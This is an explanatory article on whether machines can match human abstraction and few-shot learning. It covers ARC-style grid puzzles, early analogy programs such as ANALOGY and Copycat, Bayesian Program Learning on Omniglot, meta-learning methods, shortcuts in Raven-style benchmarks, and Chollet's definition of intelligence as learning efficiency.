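# Whether machines will match human abstraction and few-shot learning

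## What abstraction and few-shot learning are, and what it would mean to match people

Abstraction is forming a general rule or concept that holds across cases that differ in detail, and the word also refers to the rule or concept itself. Few-shot learning is learning a new task or concept from a handful of examples, or from a single example in one-shot learning. People do both constantly, usually at the same time. Researchers have asked whether computers can do the same since the field of artificial intelligence began. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, John McCarthy and three colleagues hoped for machines that would "form abstractions and concepts". Researchers have since built puzzles to measure the ability, argued about the scores and forecast the year in which machines would match people. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what matching people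 would mean.

### Rules that carry over

Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. Their example is the concept of a barrier, which anyone can recognize in a fence, an entrance exam and an import tariff, though the three look nothing alike. Someone who can spot only wire fences does not have the concept by this standard.

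Analogy extends a concept from one case to another. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as mentally mapping the essence of one situation onto a different one. In her example, people start with the idea of a bridge as something that crosses a river, and can then understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song or bridging the gender gap without being taught these uses. They can even say what is on either side of the gender gap.

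Some abstractions need many cases and others need very few. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, a researcher who also designed a well-known set of abstraction puzzles, compares two ways of forming one. Someone who keeps finding beetles in the garden groups them by how similar they look and, after seeing many, ends up with a few typical beetles to compare the next one with. A programmer who notices that two pieces of code have exactly the same structure can write one general function to replace both, and needs only those two cases. Chollet thinks nearly everything people do mixes these two processes, but the programmer's kind of abstraction is what lets people get a rule from two or three examples. Mitchell, who has worked on the subject since 1984, likewise told the magazine Communications of the ACM in 2023 that "the essence of abstraction and analogy is few-shot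 learning," and she saw little sense in pursuing humanlike abstraction with a system that needs tens of thousands of training examples.

Small children do this with tools. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, gave four- and five-year-olds about a minute with each of two unfamiliar objects. An experimenter used one of them to launch a foam toy out of a tube. The other would have worked equally well, and the children handled it too, but nobody showed them a use for it. When the experimenter asked which one they needed to make the toy fly, the children picked the demonstrated tool about three times in four (guessing would give one in two). In some of those trials, the tools had a new colour or a slightly altered shape. One demonstration had been enough for the children to form a category of tools for launching. In a simpler version of the experiment,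 even two-year-olds formed such categories.

Younger infants are less good at it. Danforth, Hirtle and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Learning and Generalization in Infant Grasps of Novel Tools*, showed 75 infants between 13 and 19 months old how to work a puzzle box with a spatula-shaped tool. The infants could transfer what they saw to a tool in a different colour, but they had less success when both the shape and the colour changed. So a claim that a machine learns as people do should specify the age of the people it is being compared with.

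### A puzzle with two examples

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), released in 2019, turns this kind of learning into puzzles that both people and computers can attempt. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of grids before and after some change, and a test grid without its "after". Grids range from one cell to thirty by thirty, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the change and produce the missing grid, and only an exact match counts.

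An invented puzzle in this format could go as follows.

*First pair.* The input is a black grid, six cells by six. A red square of four cells sits just in from the upper left corner. Lower down, against the right edge, lies a blue bar of three cells. In the output the red square is still in its place and the blue bar has gone. Plenty of rules would explain that:

- keep the red shape;
- keep the largest shape;
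- keep the square;
- keep the shape furthest to the left;
- delete the lowest shape;
- keep the topmost shape.

The second pair also uses a six-by-six grid, but with three shapes: a yellow two-cell bar in the top right corner, a red four-cell square in the middle, and a blue five-cell bar along the bottom, starting at the left edge. Only the yellow bar remains in the output. The red square is gone, so the rule can't be to keep the red shape or the square. The blue bar, which was both the largest shape and the furthest left, is gone too, so the rule can't be to keep the largest or leftmost shape. Deleting the lowest shape would have left the red square in place. (With only two shapes, deleting the lower one gives the same result as keeping the upper one, so a third shape is needed to tell those rules apart.) The only rule on the list that still fits is "keep the topmost shape."

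The test grid is ten by ten, with an orange L of three cells near the top, a green bar below it and a yellow square near the bottom. The answer is a black ten-by-ten grid with the orange L in the same place. Neither example pair had any orange, an L or a grid this size, but the rule still applies.

Two examples cannot establish a rule, because other rules will also fit them. "Keep the topmost shape, unless the grid is ten cells wide" fits both pairs but gives a different answer on the test grid. Nobody would propose that rule, and ARC relies on solvers ruling it out. Beger and colleagues explain that the puzzles are designed for a solver who has core knowledge, the basic notions that people have very early in life, such as objects, number and simple geometry, and who prefers simple combinations of those notions to complicated ones. The test therefore works as intended only if the solver and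 the designer find the same rules simple.

### What a language model does with it

Many of the systems that researchers now try on such puzzles are language models, a type of neural network. The glossary of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) defines a neural network as a network of simple neuron-like units that together perform complex computations. The units are usually arranged in layers, with data such as an image going in at one end and a response such as a label coming out at the other. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then moves on to the next example, repeating the process a very large number of times.

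A language model is a network that has gone through this with text. Its exercise is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, on general data, before the model meets any particular task; for a language model the data is text on the scale of the web. In the basic design, as Chollet explains, the weights then stay frozen while the model is in use. If somebody puts the two example pairs and the test grid into the prompt, the text that the model receives, the weights do not change at all, and whatever the model gets from the examples it gets while processing that text. Researchers call this in-context learning. (Some later systems do adjust their weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering.)

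The model usually gets no colours either. According to Beger and colleagues, nearly all ARC evaluations supply each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9. If black is 0, blue 1, red 2, green 3, yellow 4 and orange 7, the second row of the first grid in the invented puzzle reads 0 2 2 0 0 0, and the fifth reads 0 0 0 1 1 1.

### Accuracy, experience and concepts

Suppose that a system returns the right grid, with the orange L and nothing else. Has it matched a person?

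If the standard is *the same accuracy on new tasks*, a machine matches people when it is as accurate as they are over many puzzles it has not seen before. This standard is the easiest to apply, and most published scores reflect it.

A more demanding standard is *the same accuracy from as little experience*. A system trained on a million generated puzzles about keeping, deleting and moving shapes could infer the right rule, "keep the topmost shape", from the two pairs and apply it as reliably as any adult. It would still fail this standard, because the adult needed only the two pairs. The system would lack sample efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains per example or unit of experience. Chollet's 2019 formal definition of intelligence is based on this kind of efficiency.

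It is much less clear what should count as experience. The adult has not practised on a million grid puzzles, but she has spent decades looking at objects, some of them above others. She also began life with what Lake and colleagues call "start-up software", capacities present early in life, such as the expectation that objects persist and are solid. They leave open whether infants learn these or are born with them. If only the two pairs count as experience, the trained system is her equal, but if everything before them counts too, the comparison requires an estimate of how much she gained from childhood, and perhaps from evolution as well.

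The remaining standard is *the same kind of concept behind the answer*, and the digits in this example make it possible to answer correctly without meeting it. In the first pair, the shape that stays is made of 2s and the one that goes is made of 1s. In the second pair, the 4s stay and the 2s and 1s go. The shapes in the test grid are made of 7s, 3s and 4s. The rule "keep the shape with the largest number" therefore fits both pairs and gives the right answer on the test grid, though it has nothing to do with top and bottom. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, since the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, but for a program that receives tables of numbers it is about as simple as the rule the designer had in mind. A pattern that gives the right answer on a test without the concept the test is meant to check is called a shortcut.

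If the L at the top of the test grid is repainted blue and the square at the bottom orange, a person still keeps the L, but the number rule now keeps the square. Real models produce such rules. In one puzzle that Beger and colleagues used, the designers wanted the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a rule that sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two, which worked on every demonstration.

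A system can also fail in the opposite way. It might state the rule "keep the topmost shape" but draw the L one cell too far to the left, and so get no credit for a concept it had learned from two examples. A small program with no training might instead try combinations of grid operations that its author wrote until one reproduces the example pairs. This kind of search for a program is called program synthesis. If the program finds the number rule first, it answers correctly using only two examples, not counting its author's knowledge, even though that rule isn't the concept behind the puzzle.

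### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, a subject's observed behaviour, such as a test score, from competence, the underlying general ability the test is supposed to evaluate. The number rule gives performance without competence, and in the case of the misplaced L, the score hides competence. Beger and colleagues object that most AI studies report accuracy and assume it is a good proxy for competence.

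One way to check is to ask for the rule as well as the grid. Beger and colleagues sort the rules they collect into correct-intended, correct-unintended and incorrect. In the invented puzzle, "keep the topmost shape" would be correct-intended, "keep the largest number" correct-unintended, and "keep the red shape" incorrect, because it doesn't fit the second pair. They acknowledge that the rule a model gives may not be the one that led to its answer.

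Another way is to vary the case, as the repainted grid does. Odouard and Mitchell want evaluators to do this systematically: pick a concept such as "top and bottom", write many puzzles that use it in different ways, and see whether success on one carries over to the others. Psychologists use the same method with children. In *The Role of Functions and Motor Actions in Early Tool Concepts*, Zinchenko and Snedeker (2011) showed three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults a new tool, called it "a dax", and demonstrated both what it did and how to move it, so the name could have referred to either. They then showed them two more tools, one with the same function and one that called for the same hand movement. All three age groups extended the name to the tool with the same function.

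It may be unfair to hold the number rule against a machine, because a person given tables of digits might use it too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They also grant that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes desirable, such as when looking for unknown patterns in protein sequences. They favour humanlike concepts because these help a system generalise and work with people. A system that relies on the number rule will go wrong when the colours change, and its explanation will mean little to a colleague who sees a shape at the top of a grid.

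### Which people

The human score that a machine would have to match is just as unsettled. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora each try the same ten puzzles. Ann solves all except the last, Ben solves the first five and the last, and Cora solves numbers 3 to 8. Their average score is seven, and the best score is Ann's nine. If they are scored as a panel that gets credit for any puzzle at least one member solves, they score ten, since Ben solved the one Ann missed. If a majority has to solve it, they score eight.

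Suppose a machine now solves eight of the ten puzzles. It has beaten the average person, tied with the majority, and lost to Ann and to the pooled panel, so whether it has matched people depends on the comparison. The average is the natural reference for comparing the machine with a typical participant. The pooled panel shows that every puzzle is within human reach, but it is an odd comparison for a single machine, because no one person scored ten and the panel's score can only go up as more people join.

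Scores also depend on how many attempts the test allows. In the ARC Prize, the yearly competition built on these puzzles, a puzzle counts as solved if either of two attempts is right, whereas Beger and colleagues allowed both models and people only one. Comparing a human average from one attempt with a machine's score from two would favor the machine.

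## 1960s to 2018: analogy programs, handwritten characters and learning to learn

Seven years after the Dartmouth proposal, Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an early version of his program had solved a number of the puzzles in intelligence tests (*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric Analogy Problems*, 1962). The puzzles take the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?", so the solver gets one example of a change and has to apply it to a new drawing.

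### Analogies from hand-made descriptions

Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, describes how the finished program, ANALOGY, worked through one puzzle with five possible answers. Figure A is a dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a dot above another closed shape, with a Z inside the shape.

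1. The program splits each drawing into objects and works out relations between them, such as "the rectangle is inside the triangle" and "the dot is above both".
2. It looks for objects in A that reappear in B, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size. The rectangle and triangle reappear and the dot doesn't, which gives a first, very detailed rule for turning A into B.
3. It compares C with each answer. The rule removes one object and keeps two, so the program discards answer 1, which keeps all three, and answer 5, which has only the Z.
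4. For each remaining answer, it deletes from the rule whatever fails to hold in both cases. It then picks the answer whose rule has kept the most detail.

The winning rule removes the dot and moves the inner object to the left of the outer one. That gives answer 2, which everyone Evans asked had also chosen.

Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 such questions on a college test, though he hadn't yet run it on a complete one. The median student scored 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth, so by the accuracy standard a program may have been level with schoolchildren in 1964. But Evans had typed in the coordinates of every line in every drawing, a job he thought a simple line-tracing program could take over. He had also chosen the relations that ANALOGY could compute. The list of answers also helped, because the program only had to generalise its rule far enough to reach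 one of them. When Evans changed a circle in one answer to a square, ANALOGY picked the same answer by a different rule.

Mikhail Bongard's puzzles, from his 1967 book *Pattern Recognition*, show two sets of shapes, and the solver must say what distinguishes them, with no such list to choose from. An easy puzzle might contrast outlined shapes with filled ones, while harder ones can depend on almost any visual idea. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made them famous by claiming that the skill of solving them lies close to the core of pure intelligence. Others have since extended the collection to almost 400. The puzzles are awkward for computers partly because the solver has to describe a difference, which is harder to mark automatically than a choice or a grid. A programmer also has to decide which visual features a solver can describe. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024)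 still called the machine results "very limited".

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory, a general account of what makes an analogy good. According to the theory, people match relations more than surface attributes, and they prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Brian Falkenhainer and colleagues turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which Mitchell describes in her 2021 review. Given the statements revolves-around(planet, sun) and revolves-around(electron, nucleus), the program pairs the two relations because they have the same name, then pairs planet with electron and sun with nucleus because they occupy the same positions in those relations. It combines such pairs into the largest consistent sets it can and scores each set, giving extra weight to relations linked by higher-order ones such as "causes" and little weight to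 attributes such as the sun's color.

This worked well when the descriptions were good. A system that used the engine solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of figures. People had first separated the drawings into objects, and another program had described those objects using a fixed vocabulary. Mitchell objects that choosing the description is much of the work of making an analogy. For example, Joe Biden called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. To match him with the Golden Gate Bridge, someone must first decide whether "bridge" is an object, an attribute or a relation, and if it is a relation, how many things it connects. If they choose wrong, the engine has nothing to pair. Its developers have disputed this criticism, and some later versions can revise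 their descriptions to a limited extent.

### One analogy in Copycat

Hofstadter and Mitchell built Copycat, a program that works on strings of letters and describes a situation while looking for the analogy. *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) is an early report on the program. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Nearly everyone says *ijl*, although *ijd* ("replace the last letter with a d") fits the example equally well.

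For *mrrjjj*, most people answer *mrrkkk*, treating the three j's as a unit and changing them to the next letter. But the groups have lengths one, two and three, which is the same kind of sequence as a, b, c. Someone who notices this can answer *mrrjjjj*, whose groups have lengths one, two and four.

*Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) traces a Copycat run that reached this answer. The program contains a network of concepts, such as "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "length". Many small pieces of code, called codelets, each propose, test or build one structure on top of the letters. A number called the temperature starts at 100 and falls as the structures begin to fit together. The codelets choose more randomly while the temperature is high.

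After thirty codelets, the program had linked two of the j's as "the same", which made the concept of sameness more active and sent more codelets to look for it elsewhere. Other codelets found that b follows a and c follows b. By the time *abc* and *jjj* had each become a group, the temperature was 53, and the program had the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" for the example. A worse rule, "replace it with D", then replaced it by chance and raised the temperature to 58. If the program had stopped then, it would have answered *mrrddd*.

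The better rule came back, and a codelet had meanwhile labelled *rr* with its length, two, also by chance. With two groups already built in the string, the program treated the single *m* as a group of length one, an unusual step that made length relevant again. The temperature was then 36, and the answer would have been *mrrkkk*. Codelets next linked the lengths one, two and three as successors and matched the whole of *mrrjjj* to the whole of *abc*. To apply the rule to the new string, the program let "letter" slip to "group" and "letter of the alphabet" slip to "length". The rule became "replace the length of the rightmost group with its successor", and the run ended at a temperature of 11 with *mrrjjjj*.

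In 1,000 runs, Copycat gave *mrrkkk* 705 times and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times. But the rarer answer was better by the program's own measure, with an average final temperature of 21 compared with 43 for the common one (lower is better).

Copycat did not need the ready-made description that the Structure-Mapping Engine required, but its designers wrote its concept network by hand. It could apply "length" in an unexpected place only because "length" was already in the network. It also assumed that the example changed exactly one letter, and it started every problem with the same concepts because it learned nothing from earlier ones. Blank (1997) tried to replace some of this handwork with training. His program, Analogator, trained on many analogy problems with their solutions and gradually became able to make analogies itself.

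### Characters as programs

A letter from an unfamiliar alphabet is a good test of one-shot learning, since most adults can recognise it after seeing it once and can usually copy it too. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that does both. Its method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a small program for drawing it.

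The program always builds a character from strokes, each running from the moment the pen touches the paper to the moment it lifts. Strokes consist of simpler movements separated by brief pauses. A relation determines where each stroke begins: at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or independently of earlier strokes. The program adds small random variations to the movements, as a hand would, so running it twice gives two slightly different drawings.

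BPL first learns what characters are generally like from a background set of 964 characters from 30 alphabets, with recordings of how people drew them. It estimates how many strokes characters tend to have, where strokes start, which movements are common, which movements tend to follow others, and how much drawings of the same character vary. BPL uses these estimates as priors, or starting assumptions, when it processes a new character.

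It then receives one image of a new character, without the pen movements, and has to work backwards to a program. It scores each candidate by multiplying three probabilities:

P(character program) × P(this drawing, given the program) × P(this image, given the drawing)

A plus sign could be two straight strokes that cross or four short ones that meet in the middle. If both programs reproduce the image equally well, but the priors make the two-stroke program a hundred times as probable, its score is a hundred times as high. BPL cannot try every program, so a fast procedure proposes candidates from the image, and a slower search adjusts the most promising ones and keeps a handful. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits those programs to the new image and calculates how probable that image is, given the first. A high probability means that the same strokes and relations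 can explain both images without more variation than the priors allow.

The test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, each drawn by 20 people. In each trial, a person or program was given one image of a new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 different characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The 40 people tested were wrong 4.5% of the time, and BPL was wrong 3.3% of the time. A convolutional network, the usual type of neural network for images, had an error rate of 13.5%. A Siamese network, which learns to tell whether two images belong together, had an error rate of 8.0%.

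Researchers also tested BPL on drawing. Judges compared nine human copies of a new character with nine by BPL and identified the machine's set 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When BPL generated new letters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 59% when they could watch the order and direction of the strokes.

"Human-level" is a fair description of these scores, with some qualifications. Lake and colleagues tested only handwriting, and they note that people see things in it that BPL cannot represent, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional bar across a 7. The participants worked quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so 4.5% is an upper limit on human error. BPL and the competing networks also trained on different information, since BPL learned from recorded pen movements as well as images.

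Experiments with altered versions of BPL showed which parts mattered. Removing some of its learned expectations about variation raised its error rate to 11.0%, and limiting every character to a single stroke raised it to 14.0%. Cutting the background set to five alphabets, which is closer to what a person knows, had little effect on BPL. Its error rate was 4.3% with one set of five and 4.0% with another, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3% with the same sets.

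### How much to build in

Lake, Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman drew a general programme from such work in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argued that a machine that learns as people do should build causal models, as BPL does of a hand making strokes, and not only recognise patterns. It should start with some grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, combine known parts into new concepts, and use earlier learning to speed up later learning. Their two main examples were Atari games, which people pick up in minutes, and letters.

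The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2017 together with replies. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted most of the list, including the need for models. But they wanted machines to acquire those models on their own, with as little human engineering as possible, because nobody has a ready-made theory of most real situations. Steven Hansen and colleagues argued similarly in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that neural networks might come to use prior knowledge through learning alone, and that a commitment to explicit parts and rules has drawbacks. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *Causal generative models are just a start*. They held that people draw many everyday conclusions from very incomplete information, without a detailed model of how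 a scene came about.

BPL's results bear on only part of this. They show that strokes and learned expectations help BPL, and that with them five alphabets are enough. They can't show that a network would be unable to learn something equivalent from other experience. What they did provide was a number to beat, and several groups tried to beat it with far less built in. (Lake himself later trained a network to combine known parts, by a method called meta-learning for compositionality.)

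### Training on thousands of small tasks

Meta-learning means training a network on many small tasks so that it needs only a few examples to learn a new one. In each task, called an episode, a training program picks, say, 20 characters at random from the background set, gives the network one example of each, and has it classify other drawings of the same 20. The program changes the weights to reduce the errors, then starts a new episode with different characters. After tens of thousands of episodes, the network has had a lot of practice at learning characters from one example. The final test uses characters it was not trained on.

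Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell and colleagues introduced in 2017, turn each image into a list of numbers that serves as a point in space. Training moves the points for images of the same character close together. The average of a character's points is its prototype, and the network assigns a new image to the character with the nearest prototype.

To keep the calculation short, suppose the network represents each image with only two numbers. It places two examples of character A at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two examples of character B at (3, 1) and (3, 3).

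- The prototype of A is the average, (1, 0), and the prototype of B is (3, 2).
- A new image lands at (1, 1). Its squared distance from A is 0² + 1² = 1, and from B it is 2² + 1² = 5.
- The network converts distances to probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to minus each distance and dividing by the total. For A this gives e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵), or about 98%.

If the image shows B, training adjusts the weights to make B's share larger next time. During the final test the weights stay fixed, and learning a new character means averaging the points for its examples to get a prototype. With one example per character, each prototype is that example's point.

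Matching networks, from Oriol Vinyals and colleagues in 2016, compare a new image with every example separately. Each example counts toward its own label, and closer examples count for more. In the one-shot case the two methods differ only in how they measure distance. Unlike them, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, changes the weights when a new task arrives. Training aims to find good starting weights. In each episode, the program slightly adjusts a copy of the current starting weights on the few examples and measures the copy's errors on other drawings from the same task. It then shifts the starting weights in the direction that would have reduced those errors.

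On a modified version of the Omniglot test, matching networks made 6.2% errors, MAML 4.2% and prototypical networks 4.0%, all close to the human error rate or below it. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a report on three years of progress, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum pointed out that most of this work mixed characters from different alphabets in each trial, which makes them easier to tell apart. It also used more background characters, which researchers had quadrupled to 4,800 by counting each 90-degree rotation as a new character.

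So the authors ran prototypical networks on the original test. The table sets their errors beside the earlier ones.

| Learner | Same alphabet, 30 background alphabets | Same alphabet, five background alphabets (two sets) | Mixed alphabets, enlarged background |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable | not tested |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% | not tested |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% | not tested |
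| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% | 4.0% |

On the original test, the new method did no better than the plain convolutional network of 2015, and with five alphabets it did worse. Adding rotated characters brought its errors on the same-alphabet test down to 6.0%. Another network, trained on rotated and randomly distorted characters, reached an error rate of 1.5%, well below the human rate, but with a supply of practice characters that no person has had. Lake and colleagues thought the fairer comparison was with someone who knows one or a few alphabets. They conceded that BPL's built-in assumptions were controversial but called them "so far necessary" for learning from so little.

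They also complained that nobody had tried to build one system for all five of their tasks. These include drawing new examples and inventing new characters, which a network trained only to classify cannot do.

*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) noted that most published work still used the easier test, which mixed the alphabets. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, offered a harder replacement for the dataset because recent methods had become "almost perfect" on it.

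### Right answers without the question

Raven's matrices had a similar history, but the test had a worse flaw. Each row of a grid changes according to a pattern, and the solver chooses which of eight candidates belongs in the empty last cell. The original sixty problems were far too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. In 2018, David Barrett and colleagues produced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), which has 1.2 million training problems. Mitchell recounts that their best network answered 63% of the test problems correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It did notably worse when the test required combinations or values left out of the training problems.

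Chi Zhang and colleagues suspected that PGM, which was large but had little variety, rewarded familiarity with its problem types. In 2019 they released RAVEN, a more varied set of 70,000 problems. The network that had led on PGM scored 15% after training on RAVEN, the best of the methods they tried scored 60%, and college students scored about 84%. Other groups soon improved on the 60% score.

Sheng Hu and colleagues then examined how RAVEN's program generated the wrong answers. It made each of the seven by changing one attribute of the right answer at random. Suppose the right answer is a large black pentagon, and two of the wrong answers change its colour, three its shape and two its size. Of the eight candidates, six are then black, five are pentagons and six are large. Someone who has never seen the grid can therefore find the right answer by taking the most common value of each attribute.

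Hu and colleagues trained a standard image network on the eight candidate answers without the grid. It got about 90% right, more than the students had managed with the whole problem. A high score on RAVEN could therefore no longer count as evidence of reasoning about the grid, though this doesn't prove that every earlier network had used the shortcut.

They generated a corrected set, Impartial-RAVEN, on which some of the earlier methods did much worse, and groups began competing on that instead. Mitchell was not convinced that it was free of subtler shortcuts. She also objected to training networks on tens of thousands of the test's problems, which correcting the answers could not fix. Raven's test is supposed to measure a general ability that people have picked up elsewhere, and a person who had practised that much would get a meaningless score. The networks couldn't transfer what they had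 learned to any other task.

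## 2019: intelligence defined as efficiency of learning, and the first ARC puzzles

Mitchell complained that so much practice made the Raven's networks' scores meaningless. The same complaint applies to any test of skill, and Chollet (2019) made it a general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC. Researchers had been comparing machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet objected that a developer can "buy" any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, and that this hides how well the system would cope with something new.

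Chollet treats intelligence as the process that produces new skills, and any one skill as a product of that process. Suppose a chess program consists of an enormous table of positions, each with a good move next to it. If the table is large enough, the program will beat most people, but it is useless once somebody changes a rule of the game. Its skill comes from the data its developer supplied. Another developer could work out a strategy himself and write it into a program, whose skill would then come from his reasoning. Both programs will beat a beginner who learned the rules this morning, but only the beginner learned to play, and did so in a few hours.

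He also wants the test to be new to the developer. Chollet (2023), in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, defines developer-aware generalisation as the ability to handle situations that the makers of a system, including whoever prepared its training data, could not have anticipated. If the test were not new to the developer, a system might look adaptable only because its developer had guessed what the test would contain.

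### The formula

In words, Chollet's definition makes intelligence the rate at which a learner turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills, at tasks that are worth doing and that require it to adapt. What the learner starts with he calls its priors. The full formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = average over tasks T of [ w(T) × θ(T) × Σ prob(C) × GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

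- T is one task from whatever range of tasks the measurement covers.
- θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and w(T) is a weight for how much the people doing the measuring value that skill.
- C is a curriculum, one of the courses of training that the system might receive, and prob(C) is its probability. The sum Σ covers only the curricula after which the system reaches θ(T), so a system that often fails to learn the task scores lower.
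- GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

The last three depend on the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, and F the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations alone. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | X) is the number of bits still needed to produce S when X is already available. Then:

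- GD = H(S | F and the untrained system) / H(S)
- P = [H(S) − H(S | the untrained system)] / H(S)
- E = the sum, over all steps of training, of [H(S | the system so far) − H(S | the system so far and the new data)] / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that neither the training situations nor the system's starting knowledge supplies. Chollet describes it in words as the part that the training solution explains, but his formula measures the part left unexplained. Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant, new information in the training data, so examples without such information don't add to it, however many there are.

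An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that S is 1,000 bits long, and that two systems, A and B, both start with 200 bits of it, so P = 0.2 for each. They study the same examples, which together with their starting knowledge leave 500 bits unexplained, so GD = 0.5. System A absorbs the examples at first sight and gets 300 bits from them, so E = 0.3. System B absorbs so little that it has to go through them again and again. Information that a learner fails to absorb is still new to it the next time, and the formula counts it again, so B's total climbs to 2,300 bits and E = 2.3. Both reach the same skill in the end. If that skill has a weighted value of 1 and each system's curriculum is certain, their scores on this one task are:

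- A: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1
- B: 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2

An ordinary test would rate them as equals, but by this definition A is five times as intelligent. A third system, whose programmer wrote in all 1,000 bits, would score zero however well it performed, because it would not need to generalise. A system whose training covers every situation it will ever meet, like the table of chess positions, would also score zero.

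Nobody can fill in the formula for a real system. No general method can find the shortest program that does a job, because ruling out a shorter candidate can require knowing whether it will ever stop running, and no program can decide that for all programs. Filling in the formula would also require knowing everything relevant that the system contains before training, which for a person might mean the contents of a newborn's mind. Chollet acknowledged the problem and asked for a "computable approximation".

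ARC does not calculate one either. It is designed to keep the denominator small and roughly equal for everyone, by allowing only knowledge that all people share and giving only a few examples of each rule. The score is the number of tasks solved. This still measures skill, but under conditions meant to make it hard to gain skill through extra knowledge or practice, and it is evidence of intelligence only as far as those conditions hold.

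### How ARC-AGI-1 is built

Chollet publicly released 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, all in the same grid format as the invented puzzle in the first section, and kept another 200 hidden. A typical task has three example pairs and one test grid. Each task follows a different rule, so a solver can't practice one rule on thousands of examples the way the Raven's networks did. The training tasks are meant to introduce a solver to the format and to the core knowledge that the other tasks draw on.

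That knowledge falls into four groups, which *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* illustrates with typical puzzles:

- *Objects.* Cells of one colour that touch form a thing, even when something partly covers it, and things can collide. A shape might fall until it lands on another.
- *Goals.* Some grids make sense as the solution to a problem, such as the shortest way through a maze.
- *Numbers.* A solver may have to count shapes, sort them by size or do sums with numbers below ten.
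- *Geometry.* Shapes rotate, grow, shift and repeat, and lines join them up.

Chollet left language and learned facts out of the puzzles. The solver has to draw the answer, with no multiple-choice options from which to infer it, as there were in RAVEN. The largest grid has 900 cells, each with ten possible colours, so it can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, only one of which is correct.

The 2019 rules gave a solver three attempts at each test grid, with no feedback except "right" or "wrong". The ARC Prize later cut this to two. Competitors never see the hidden tasks, because they submit code that runs offline on the organisers' machine. Later competitions used 100 hidden tasks.

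Chollet acknowledged many of the test's weaknesses. He had not measured how much generalisation each task required or shown that ARC scores predict anything else about a person or a machine. All-or-nothing marking was crude, and he thought a solver should ideally be able to test ideas and see the results. Core knowledge might be different from what psychologists believed, or the puzzles might capture it badly. Some of the 1,000 tasks probably shared concepts, which could allow shortcuts.

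### How well people do

Chollet's three testers in 2019 had high IQs, and for each test task at least one of them found the answer. This showed that people could solve the tasks, but not how many could. ARC's organisers usually cite figures from two people who tried the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task.

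Ordinary people did much worse in *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 of them. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and most got five tasks picked at random from either the training set or the public evaluation set. Each person first had to pass a tutorial and a quiz, then got three attempts per task with no time limit. About ten people tried each evaluation task. On average, they solved 64.2% of these tasks within three attempts, 60.2% within two and 47.8% on the first.

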